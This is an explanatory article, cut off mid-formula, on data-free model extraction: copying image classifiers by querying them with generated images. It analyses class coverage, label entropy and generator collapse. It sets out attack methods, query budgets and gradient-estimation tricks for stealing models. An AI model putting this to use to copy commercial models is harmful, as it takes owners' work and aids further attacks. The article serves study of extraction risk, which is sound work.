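# Class coverage and diversity of synthetic queries in data-free model extraction

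## How a model is copied without its training data

Data-free model extraction is a way to copy a machine-learning model without its training data. The copier sends artificial inputs to the model, records the outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Most published experiments copy image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories. A neural network called a generator turns random numbers into artificial pictures, and the copy learns only from these. If the original puts most of them into two or three categories, the copy gets few examples of the others. Class coverage is the share of categories that appear among the original's outputs. Diversity is a looser term for how much the pictures differ from one another.

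### Classifiers, labels and queries

A classifier assigns each input to one of K fixed classes. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these values. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. This divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, though a region is often in many pieces. The borders where the chosen class changes are called decision boundaries. Softmax has no output for "none of these", so the regions fill the whole space and even an image of pure static gets a class.

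The target (also called the victim or teacher) is the model someone wants to copy, and the surrogate (also called the clone, student or substitute) is the copy. A query is one input sent to the target for an answer. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to models, typically charging per query. Customers have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and receive answers but cannot see the network's weights. Prices and rate limits determine the query budget, which is the number of queries a copier can make.

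How much information each query provides depends on the form of the answer. A service can return only the top class (a hard label), the full list of class probabilities (a soft label), or something in between, such as the top five classes with their scores. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explained why the small probabilities are useful. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. Ratios like these carry information about how the classifier generalises, and a hard label omits them. On a ten-class task, a hard label can convey at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits.

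### Who wants to know

Owners of commercial models study extraction to find out how exposed their models are. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) groups attackers by motive. Some are motivated by theft and want a working model without the cost of collecting data and training. As an example of that cost, the paper gives a 2019 figure of 61,000 dollars for a single training run of one Google model. Others are motivated by reconnaissance and use a close copy on their own computer to look for inputs that fool the original, or for traces of the private data behind it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems, treats extraction as one of four broad families of threat and notes that a successful copy makes several of the other attacks easier.

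Engineers arrived at the same technique because they often want to shrink a large network to run on a small device. The standard method is knowledge distillation, which trains a small network on the large one's soft labels. The inputs used for this are called the transfer set. This is usually the original training data, but owners may withhold that data for legal or privacy reasons, or it may be too big to send. In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a generator that trains in competition with the small network. They had access to the large network's weights, and work on extraction adapted their design to do without that access.

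### The game between generator and surrogate

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that later papers most often use as a baseline. One round goes as follows.

1. The program draws a list of random numbers, z, from a normal distribution and feeds it to the generator G, which turns it into an image G(z). At the start this image is noise, a weakness that *DiMEx* (2026) tries to remove by starting from a ready-trained image model.
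2. The target T and the surrogate S both classify the image.
3. A disagreement loss L puts a number on the gap between the two answers.
4. The surrogate's weights change so as to make that number smaller.
5. The generator's weights change so as to make it larger, which means moving towards images on which the surrogate still gets the target's answer wrong.

Truong and colleagues work with batches of 256 images and make five surrogate updates for every generator update, until the query budget runs out. In one line, the game is

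$$\min_{S}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,L\big(T(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\,\big]$$

The E stands for the average over random draws of z. The surrogate minimises this average and the generator maximises it.

For L, the method uses the ℓ1 distance between the target's and surrogate's logits, which is the sum of the absolute differences over the K classes. A service normally returns probabilities, so the logits have to be recovered from them. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit plus a constant that is the same for every class of that image. Since the logits of the tested networks average very close to zero, subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant almost exactly. On one benchmark, the method reached 88.1% accuracy with ℓ1 and 76.7% with the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions.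 Truong and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to vanishing gradients, because the divergence flattens out as the surrogate approaches the target and leaves the generator little to learn from.

Step 5 is difficult with only black-box access. Training the generator requires a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss, and part of that gradient depends on the target's weights, which the attacker can't see. Truong and colleagues estimate it by changing the image slightly in a random direction, querying the target again and measuring how the loss changes. Many later methods avoid the extra queries by using gradients of the surrogate, or of two surrogates trained side by side.

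The estimate is crude because it uses a single random direction per image, but it suffices as long as it points to the uphill side. When the researchers reversed it at random half the time, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeded 20%. The estimate also takes two queries for each image in a generator update, so only five queries in seven go to training the surrogate. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two-surrogate design. If two surrogates disagree about an image, at least one of them must differ from the target, so their disagreement can stand in for the disagreement between surrogate and target, which cannot be differentiated.

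### Ready-made pictures against generated ones

This machinery would be unnecessary if a copier could simply use downloaded public images as the transfer set. Truong and colleagues first tested whether that works, using the small image collections that most of this literature relies on. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour and 32 pixels square, spread over ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers (73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing), and MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits. The researchers trained one target on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, queried each with at most 50,000 distinct images from these collections, and measured the surrogate's accuracy on the target's own test set. They also tried random noise as queries.

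| Source of the queries | CIFAR-10 target (95.5% accurate) | SVHN target (96.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, five of the ten digits only | not tested | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 target, the copy's accuracy depends heavily on how close the query images are to the original training data. CIFAR-100 images work well, giving 93.5%, and the paper points out that both CIFAR datasets are subsets of one larger image collection. House numbers give at most 66.6% across all the settings tried, and handwritten digits 37.2%. Noise gives 10.0%, the same as guessing among ten equally common classes.

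For the SVHN target, by contrast, noise alone yields a surrogate with 84.1% accuracy, so a high score on SVHN is weak evidence that a generator is good. More surprisingly, the five-digit row shows that leaving out half the classes barely reduced the surrogate's accuracy, at least on this easy task with real photographs and soft labels.

With no real images, the generator-based method reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries, or 0.92 times the target's accuracy, and 89.9% after 30 million. On SVHN it reached 95.2% after 2 million. The CIFAR-10 result is far better than the results from querying with house numbers or handwritten digits, but some way below the result from CIFAR-100 images. These comparisons are not quite equal, because 20 million queries is 400 times the other test's cap of 50,000 distinct images. The total also excludes any queries used to tune the method's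 settings, to which the authors say accuracy can be sensitive.

These figures date from 2020 and 2021, and later methods exceed them. Beetham and colleagues, for example, report 91.34% on CIFAR-10 with the same budget. The figures also depend on generous conditions. When Beetham and colleagues adapted the older method to hard labels, its accuracy fell from 88.10% to 68.40%. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, re-ran it with soft labels and 30 million queries and got only 59.09%. They did not match the generator's range of pixel values to the range the target expects, because an outsider would rarely know the target's range. That mismatch probably explains much of the gap, but they didn't test its effect separately. Truong and colleagues also got a lower result when they reproduced MAZE, a rival method from the same period. Their version reached 45.6%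 on CIFAR-10, well below what its inventors had reported. Comparisons of accuracy figures from different papers therefore warrant some caution.

### Accuracy and agreement

Every figure so far is an accuracy, the share of test images that the surrogate classifies correctly. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test images on which the surrogate and target give the same top class, right or wrong. A thief mostly wants accuracy, but someone looking for inputs that fool the target wants agreement, because a faithful copy repeats the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues observe that the two aims conflict whenever the target is imperfect.

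The accuracies of two models limit how often they can agree but don't determine it. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independent models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of a test set. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of it, because they can both be right on at most 55% and both be wrong in the same way on at most 5%. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy of the other, because their errors together cover at most 30%. To find out how much agreement comes from copying, Stanton and colleagues also train a student on a different teacher and check how often that student agrees with the first teacher.

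The same arithmetic applies to the CIFAR-10 result above. A surrogate with 88.1% accuracy and a target with 95.5% could agree on between 83.6% and 92.6% of the test images. This uncertainty is a slight problem because Truong and colleagues define the goal of extraction as matching the target's top class but report accuracy.

A student can even become less accurate as it agrees more with its teacher. Stanton and colleagues distilled a CIFAR-100 network into a student with the same architecture and added generated images to the transfer set. Agreement rose but test accuracy fell, because the student had initially been more accurate than its teacher.

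Perfect agreement seems out of reach for this kind of training in practice. Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the target's exact training set, the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and still got only about 93.4% agreement on test images. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 60.2%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%, across several datasets and amounts of data. Some extraction papers have begun to measure the similarity between copy and target directly. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024), for example, introduces a "consistency rate".

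A copier with no real data cannot compute either number on realistic images, and so cannot tell when to stop. In one run of a later method, Nguyen and colleagues measured the surrogate's accuracy at 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula averages the disagreement loss over individual images. It has no term for the class the target assigns to an image or for the number of classes in a batch. With the surrogate held fixed, the generator would score highest by producing only the images on which the two models disagree most, even if the target assigned them all to the same class.

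Fang and colleagues argue that the game corrects this by itself. If the generator keeps producing near-duplicates, the surrogate soon fits them, the loss there drops, and the generator has to produce something else. They report that almost every image their generator made was different. Their argument is reasonable for images but doesn't carry over to classes, because the generator can keep making different images of the same class. Beetham and colleagues state that the generator's loss does not directly promote a diversity of classes. They found the Truong generator's images less evenly spread over the ten CIFAR-10 classes than their own generator's, and they expect the problem to grow with the number of classes. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) names query diversity as one of the key factors in how well extraction works. In the original game, the generator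 searches for disagreement, so its queries may never reach all the target's classes.

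## Class coverage, class balance and diversity

Papers on extraction use the word "diversity" for at least four properties of a set of queries, and a generator can do well on one and badly on another. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* defines diversity as the entropy of the target's predicted probabilities, so it measures only the target's outputs, not how the images look. In *SCME*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask that the target's labels include all the expected classes and that the images within each class differ from one another. They argue that earlier methods ignored the differences within classes.

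### Four properties and three awkward cases

- Class coverage, as before, is the share of the target's K classes that appear among its answers.
- Class balance is how evenly the queries fall across the classes that appear.
- Within-class diversity is how much the queries that the target puts in one class differ from each other.
- Boundary coverage is how many of the borders between the target's classes have queries near them, and along how much of their length.

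The target model's answers are enough to compute class coverage and balance. Measuring diversity within a class also requires a way to compare images, and measuring boundary coverage also requires a way to locate the decision boundaries.

Ecologists and economists use similar terms. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) uses "variety" for the number of types present and "balance" for how evenly individuals are spread across them, which correspond to class coverage and class balance. "Disparity" measures how different the types are from each other (robins from whales, say), so it is not the same as within-class diversity, which is about differences among the robins.

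Suppose someone sends 10,000 queries to a target with ten classes. The table shows three extreme ways to spend them.

| The 10,000 queries | Classes reached | Class balance | Within-class diversity | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image per class, repeated 1,000 times | 10 | perfect | none | ten points at most |
| Varied images, all in one class | 1 | perfect, but trivially | high | at most one side of that class's borders |
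| Images crowded along the border between cat and dog | 2 | perfect, if half fall on each side | high or low | one border |

If the target always returns the same output for the same image, the repeated set yields only ten distinct outputs, so 9,990 of the queries are wasted. The set still has perfect class coverage and class balance.

The set with a single class has the opposite defect. If the target returns hard labels, a surrogate that predicts "bird" for every query fits all 10,000 labels without learning anything about birds. Soft labels would still carry some information about the other nine classes.

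A surrogate trained on the crowded set would learn a lot about telling cats from dogs, but the border between those two classes is a small part of what it has to copy. Ten classes make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, though not every pair necessarily shares a border. Liu and colleagues handle borders separately from their two kinds of diversity. After generating images, they blend random pairs pixel by pixel to get queries that explore the borders better.

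### Measures based on the labels

Write T_k(x) for the probability that the target gives to class k on query x. The average over N queries is

$$p_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_k(x_i)$$

With hard labels, T_k(x) is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest, so p_k is the share of queries in class k.

The simplest measure is the number of classes that appear at least once among the hard labels. Dividing it by K gives class coverage. Because a single stray query can add a class, some authors set a minimum. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019), a paper on image generators in general, counts one of M clusters as covered only if it receives at least 0.01·N/M of the N samples, which is a hundredth of an equal share. For 10,000 queries and ten classes, the minimum would be ten queries.

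The number of classes covered also depends on the number of queries examined. A generator that produces each of 100 classes with equal probability would miss seven or eight of them, on average, in a batch of 256 queries. Coverage figures from single batches are therefore too low when there are many classes, and figures from different papers are comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of queries.

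Label entropy takes the shares into account:

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

The entropy H(p) is zero when only one class occurs and ln K when all K classes are equally frequent. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Entropy is hard to interpret because equal changes in nats do not correspond to equal changes in the number of classes. The effective number of classes, e raised to H(p), solves this problem by expressing diversity as a number of classes. van Dam describes it as the number of types in an imaginary, perfectly even collection with the same diversity.

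*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* reports label entropies for six sets of queries sent to one CIFAR-10 target. The converted values follow.

| Queries | Label entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) | 1.05 | 2.9 |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| The paper's own generator | 1.95 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 8.7 |
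| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 10.0 |

The maximum entropy for ten classes is ln 10, or 2.30. The generator's 1.95 is 85% of that, but it corresponds to an even spread over only about seven classes. Noise has just over half the maximum entropy, which corresponds to an even spread over about a third of the classes.

The target may have used more than four classes even when the effective number is 3.3. Suppose one class gets 91% of the queries and the other nine get 1% each. All ten classes appear, but the entropy is 0.50 nats and the effective number is 1.6. Dividing the effective number by the number of classes that appear gives van Dam's measure of balance, here 0.16. This measure equals 1 whenever all queries fall in one class, so it means little without the class count.

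Both the count and the effective number belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* explains how a parameter q controls the weight of rare types. At q = 0, every type counts equally, however rare, which gives the plain count. At q = 1, the result is e raised to the entropy. At q = 2, it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which largely discounts rare types. For the lopsided example, the three values are 10, 1.6 and 1.2.

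Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution u, in which every class has share 1/K:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{1/K}=\ln K-H(p)$$

For a fixed K, this divergence decreases as label entropy increases, and its best value is zero. The order of the two distributions matters because swapping u and p makes the divergence infinite if any class is missing.

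*PacGAN* (2017) studies mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same few outputs whatever random numbers it receives. It reports both the class count and the divergence, and notes that the count ignores imbalance. Each test image stacks three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 classes. In one comparison, one method reached 327 classes on average with a divergence of 4.66, which corresponds to about 9 effective classes. Another reached only 264 but had a divergence of 3.32, or about 36 effective classes. The conversion is rough because the figures are averages over several runs, but the method that reached more classes clearly covered them less evenly.

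### Vague answers and confident ones

Label entropy has a more serious weakness when the target returns soft labels. A three-class target and two sets of three queries illustrate this.

In set A, the target gives each of three queries the probabilities (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). In set B, it gives the three queries (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). The average probabilities are (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) for A and exactly one third per class for B. The label entropies are therefore 1.0985 and 1.0986 nats, both practically ln 3, and both sets have an effective number of 3.0. But a service that returns only hard labels would return the first class for every query in A and a different class for each query in B.

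What differs is where the entropy comes from. Label entropy always splits into two parts:

$$H(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(T(x_i)\big)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_i)\,\|\,p\big)$$

The first part is the average entropy of the single answers, in other words how vague the target is about each query. The rest measures how far the single answers lie from their average. To derive the split, write out the divergence for one query:

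$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x_i)\,\|\,p\big)=-H\big(T(x_i)\big)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}T_k(x_i)\ln p_k$$

Averaging T_k(x_i) over the queries gives p_k, so the last sum, with its minus sign, becomes H(p). Rearranging gives the formula above.

The average divergence is the mutual information between query and label, or how much knowing the query reduces uncertainty about its class. Raising e to the power of each part turns the sum into a product, as van Dam does for total, within-group and between-group diversity.

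| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Label entropy (nats) | 1.0985 | 1.0986 |
| Average entropy of single answers | 1.0985 | 0.112 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.987 |
| Effective number of classes, as a product | 3.0 = 3.0 × 1.0 | 3.0 = 1.12 × 2.68 |
| Different hard labels | 1 | 3 |

All of A's entropy comes from uncertainty about the class of each query, while nearly all of B's comes from variation between queries. Only mutual information distinguishes the two sets. With hard labels, the uncertainty within each query is zero, so label entropy equals mutual information and either measure works.

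Image generation researchers have used the same quantity for a decade, through the Inception Score. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) introduced the score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as an automatic test of whether generated pictures were good. They ran each picture through Inception, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, and looked for a confident answer on each picture and varied answers across the set. The score combines both criteria by raising e to the average divergence between the individual answers and their mean. Its logarithm is the mutual information, as Barratt and Sharma (2018) explain in *A Note on the Inception Score*. For K classes, the score ranges from 1 to K, as *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) notes. If the target replaces Inception, the score is 1.0 for set A and 2.68 for set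 B.

This distinction is easy to miss in practice. Nguyen and colleagues train their generator with a term that is optimal when the mean probability of every class in a batch is 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and they describe such a batch as having high class diversity. Set A nearly reaches that optimum. *SCME* describes a loss that pulls each image towards a randomly chosen class, which would produce something like set B. However, probably because of a slip in the notation, the printed formula sums p ln p image by image, and minimising that would push the output for every image towards the uniform distribution, as in set A.

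A copier does not always want high mutual information. Suppose three queries each lie exactly on a different border of a three-class target, with probabilities (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½). Label entropy is again ln 3, but each answer has an entropy of ln 2, so the score is only 1.5. Yet these queries could be the most useful ones for locating the borders. The score also does not penalize repetition. If the target's answers are confident, one image per class repeated a thousand times gets the top score.

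Salimans and colleagues recommend using about 50,000 images to compute the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma criticise the usual practice of computing the score on chunks of 5,000 and averaging the results, because 5,000 images are too few to estimate the shares of 1,000 classes.

### Whose labels count

Every measure so far uses the target's labels, and labels from another classifier could give quite different values for the same images. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how large the difference can be. They made 100 images of random noise, matched to CIFAR-10 in mean and variance, and gave the same kind of noise to four networks trained on that dataset.

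| Network | Labels given to the noise | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet40 | cat 100% | 1.0 |
| ResNet56 | bird 100% | 1.0 |
| PyramidNet110 | cat 95%, bird 5% | 1.2 |
| DiaResNet164 | cat 77%, bird 23% | 1.7 |

ImageNet networks behaved similarly. One labelled 99.3% of the noise images chain mail, another labelled 93.6% prayer rug, and a third labelled 98.9% doormat. So the target can label an image "bird" even if it looks like television static to a person, and the surrogate then learns that label.

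Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all noise images as birds. Dai retrained the network from different random starting weights and tried other architectures, and the prediction was still bird, which suggested that the dataset was the cause. The result from Menn and colleagues weakens that conclusion somewhat. The dataset may narrow the prediction to bird or cat, but which of the two it is seems to depend on the particular network.

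These results also cast some doubt on the 1.20 nats for noise in the earlier table. Hard labels split between two classes have an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Either the target in that table assigned noise to more classes than the four networks here did, perhaps because the noise was of a different kind, or part of the 1.20 nats comes from vagueness, as in set A. We can't tell which from the entropy alone.

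A set of queries can cover every class according to the target model's labels even when a person would not recognise any of the classes in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by random mutation, keeping those a network assigned most confidently to each class. In under 50 generations, this produced images that the network labelled as each of the ten handwritten digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though no person would recognise them as digits. Full coverage was much harder to reach with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, where mutating individual pixels for 20,000 generations produced images with at least 99% confidence for only 45 classes. Some images evolved with a different encoding also fooled a second network, but others fooled only the network they were evolved for.

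In extraction, the target's labels define coverage because the surrogate trains on them. Scores from an unrelated classifier can mislead. Barratt and Sharma computed the Inception Score of 50,000 real CIFAR-10 training images with three versions of the Inception network and got 11.2, 9.7 and 10.9. A ten-class classifier could not produce a score above ten. The ImageNet classes that Inception assigned most often to these images included "milk can" and "threshing machine". Barratt and Sharma advise using the score only with a network trained on the same data as the generator. A copier without data has no such network but can query the target instead.

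Many extraction methods use the surrogate's labels to train the generator, because the target supplies no gradients. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, argue that the surrogate becomes a suitable substitute as it learns to imitate the target. That is plausible late in training, but early on the surrogate may spread a batch evenly over ten classes while the target classifies every image as a bird. The surrogate's label entropy is then ln 10, even though the batch covers only one of the target's ten classes. Checking for this requires no extra queries, since the copier already has the target's outputs for every image the surrogate has trained on.

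## Why generators settle on few categories

A generator can produce whole batches of "birds" for several reasons. The target may assign most meaningless images to a few classes even before the generator has been trained. The disagreement loss may reward concentrating on a few classes. The surrogate's gradients may be useless for classes it has not learned. Or the target may make images of some classes easier to generate than others. All four could be true at once, but each has different implications for when the concentration appears and what would remove it.

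### Most static lands in a few classes

An untrained generator produces images with no recognizable content, but the target model still assigns each one to a class. If it assigns most of them to two or three classes, the queries start out concentrated in those classes, whatever the loss function is.

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, counted the labels that four small networks gave to noise. They made 600,000 images of 28 by 28 random black or white pixels, using ten values between 0.01 and 0.91 for the chance of a white pixel. Each network had ten classes, so an even spread would have put 60,000 images in each. They then trained a copy with the same architecture on the soft labels.

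| Target's training data | Images in the rarest class | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 198 (the digit 6) | 99.03% | 95.93% |
| KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) | 272 | 94.79% | 81.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 12 (sneakers) | 92.16% | 75.31% |
| notMNIST (letters A to J) | 3,950 (the letter J) | 88.62% | 10.47% |

Every class appeared, so class coverage was 100% for all four targets, but the classes were very unbalanced. To compensate, the researchers gave images from rare classes more weight in training. If the weights were inversely proportional to class size, as is usual, each of the 12 sneaker images counted 5,000 times as much as an image from a class of average size. The weighting wasn't enough, and the copy seemed to label most shoes as sandals.

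Class balance alone does not explain whether a copy succeeds. The notMNIST experiment had by far the most images in its rarest class, yet the copy did no better than guessing, so a shortage of labels for one letter was not the cause.

The same kind of skew appears with larger samples. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, sent a million noise images to a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, and it labelled most of them 8. They also tested seven ImageNet networks on a million images of more structured noise, built from wave patterns found in CIFAR-10 photographs. Depending on the network, between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 classes received no images, and two networks gave every image the same label. These networks normally take 224×224-pixel images, and the noise images were only 32×32, which may have made the skew more extreme.

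Some networks spread noise over more classes than others. The CIFAR-10 networks that Menn and colleagues tested classified noise as cat or bird, but one of their ImageNet networks assigned it to at least six classes, including window screen (78.8%), jean (13.7%) and tennis ball (3.8%).

Nobody seems to have a tested explanation of why networks assign noise to particular classes. Dai found evidence against one explanation, which is that noise triggers none of the features the network detects. The scores would then reduce to the constants that the last layer adds for each class, and the class with the largest constant would win. But in a network that labels noise "bird", bird did not have the largest constant, and the contribution from the features was not small. Menn and colleagues suggest that cats and birds vary so much in shape and posture in CIFAR-10 that networks default to them for anything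 unclear. For ImageNet, they point out that the winning classes, such as doormats and window screens, consist of grids and squares. Both suggestions fit the data, but Menn and colleagues made them after seeing the results.

Noise is also only a stand-in for an untrained generator's output. Generators of this type enlarge a small grid of numbers in steps, so neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, unlike in static. That difference could matter a lot. When Roberts and colleagues compared types of noise on the digit classifier, with a smaller set of images, the copy reached 11.72% accuracy with uniformly random grey levels and 98.02% with noise in which neighbouring pixels were correlated. They did not publish class counts for each type, so we don't know how much of the accuracy gap came from class balance.

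Some evidence suggests that the skew toward one label isn't limited to noise. Dai trained a network on only cats and dogs, then tested it on the other CIFAR-10 classes and on noise. It labelled 93.1% of the ships, 91.9% of the planes and all of the noise as cats. Horses were the only other class it labelled mostly as dogs. So a generator could move from noise to images with real structure and still get the same label for most of them.

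A more basic objection is that all this concerns only the generator's starting point. With the batch sizes and query budget of Truong and colleagues, the generator gets about 11,000 updates. That is enough for it to move away from that point, but whether it does depends on the loss function.

### Collapse is optimal against a fixed surrogate

The disagreement loss is an average over separate queries, and this has a simple consequence. Hold the surrogate S fixed and write d(x) = L(T(x), S(x)) for its disagreement with the target on an image x. Let x* be an image with the largest disagreement. Then for any generator G,

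$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[d(G(z))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[d(x^{*})\big]\;=\;d(x^{*}),$$

because no image has a larger disagreement than x*. A generator that outputs x* for every z reaches this bound, so it is optimal.

The proof needs only two assumptions. First, a worst image must exist, which it does if pixel values have fixed limits and the loss changes continuously with the image. Second, the generator must be able to produce that image for every z, which a flexible enough network can do by setting the weights on its random input to zero. If x* is the only worst image, every other strategy is strictly worse for the generator. If several images tie, the generator may spread its output over them but gains nothing by it.

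Small differences between classes are enough to make a generator favor one class. Suppose the largest disagreement is 5.0 for images of birds and 4.9 for each of the other nine classes. A generator that spread its queries evenly over the highest-disagreement image from each class would score 4.91, while one that produced only the highest-disagreement bird would score 5.0. The even spread would surely teach the surrogate more, but the loss has no term for how much the surrogate learns.

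Even if the surrogate matched the target perfectly, the loss would not favour coverage, because d(x) would be zero for every image and all generators would score the same.

The argument is familiar from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator competes with a network that learns to tell its images from real ones (the discriminator). *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the best generator against a fixed discriminator turns every random input into an image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

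### The worst image moves

The main reason not to read much into the proof is that real surrogates don't stay fixed. Like Fang and colleagues, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (2021) points out that the generator has to produce different images once the student has learned the current ones. Over many rounds, it could therefore cover all the classes.

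The generator could move on to new categories, but nothing guarantees that it will. It changes in small steps, and the gradient describes only how disagreement changes close to its current images. If the surrogate has learned one kind of cat, the nearest images that cause new disagreement may well be of another kind of cat.

A very small change to an image is often enough to move it into another class, but only if the change is in particular directions. Menn and colleagues changed each pixel of 200 photographs by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in directions calculated from 270 other networks. This lowered the average accuracy of four ImageNet networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while random changes of the same size left it at 81.8%. A generator with an accurate gradient towards another class could therefore reach it quickly, while one that drifted at random might stay in the same class for a long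 time.

A generator that reaches every class may still reach them one at a time. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) describes how a GAN's generator can settle on one cluster of the data, move to another when the discriminator learns to reject the first, and keep switching throughout training. If a generator for extraction did the same with ten classes, its effective number of classes would be 1 in each batch but 10 over a full cycle. Label entropy calculated over the whole run could therefore look perfect even though the surrogate never trained on two classes in the same batch.

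Taking classes in turn harms surrogates because neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The 2021 paper on forgetting illustrates it with points on a plane that belong to a red, a green or a blue class. The student trains on a fresh set of artificial points in each round, and after the third set it has lost what it had learned about green. With hard labels, this happens because each update during a long run of "bird" answers moves the surrogate closer to answering "bird" for every input.

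Two other papers on distillation give the same explanation. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (2022) attributes forgetting to large shifts in the generated images and adds images from a slowly changing average of the generator's past versions. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (2023) argues that the constant change in the images also slows the student's convergence.

The most detailed evidence on this drift in model extraction comes from Nguyen and colleagues. They compared DisGUIDE, an existing two-surrogate method, with their own MetaDFME, which they designed to make the generated images change less from round to round. In each round, MetaDFME makes a temporary copy of the generator, adapts it to the current surrogates in two steps, and uses it to produce the queries. The original generator then moves only part of the way towards the copy. The table gives the surrogate's mean accuracy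 on CIFAR-10, with hard labels and 10 million queries. The 95% confidence intervals come from repeated measurements during each quarter of the run.

| Part of the query budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

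After the first quarter, MetaDFME is more accurate and steadier than DisGUIDE. The intervals reflect ordinary improvement as well as swings, since accuracy that climbs quickly also varies a lot within a quarter. But DisGUIDE's accuracy did swing widely, even though both methods store up to a million old queries and retrain on them to prevent forgetting.

This makes it likely that drift in the queries harms the surrogate, but it is much weaker evidence about classes. Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy, not which classes the target assigned to the queries in each round, and they say only that the swings "could be attributed to" the shifting images. Both methods also include a term that rewards an even spread over classes, so the drift could consist largely of changes within classes, with every class present throughout. Finding out whether a generator cycles through classes would require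 recording the target's labels for each batch.

### Gradients towards classes the surrogate has not learned

The argument so far depends on the generator getting a usable gradient. When that gradient comes only from the surrogate, neglecting a class may lead the generator to keep neglecting it.

Suppose a surrogate has never trained on an image that the target calls a truck. With hard labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, every query from another class pushes the surrogate's logit for trucks down, and nothing pushes it up. The probability of a truck, s_k, becomes tiny almost everywhere. Writing a_j for the surrogate's logits, the direction in the image that would raise this probability is

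$$\nabla_x s_k \;=\; s_k\Big(\nabla_x a_k-\sum_{j} s_j\,\nabla_x a_j\Big).$$

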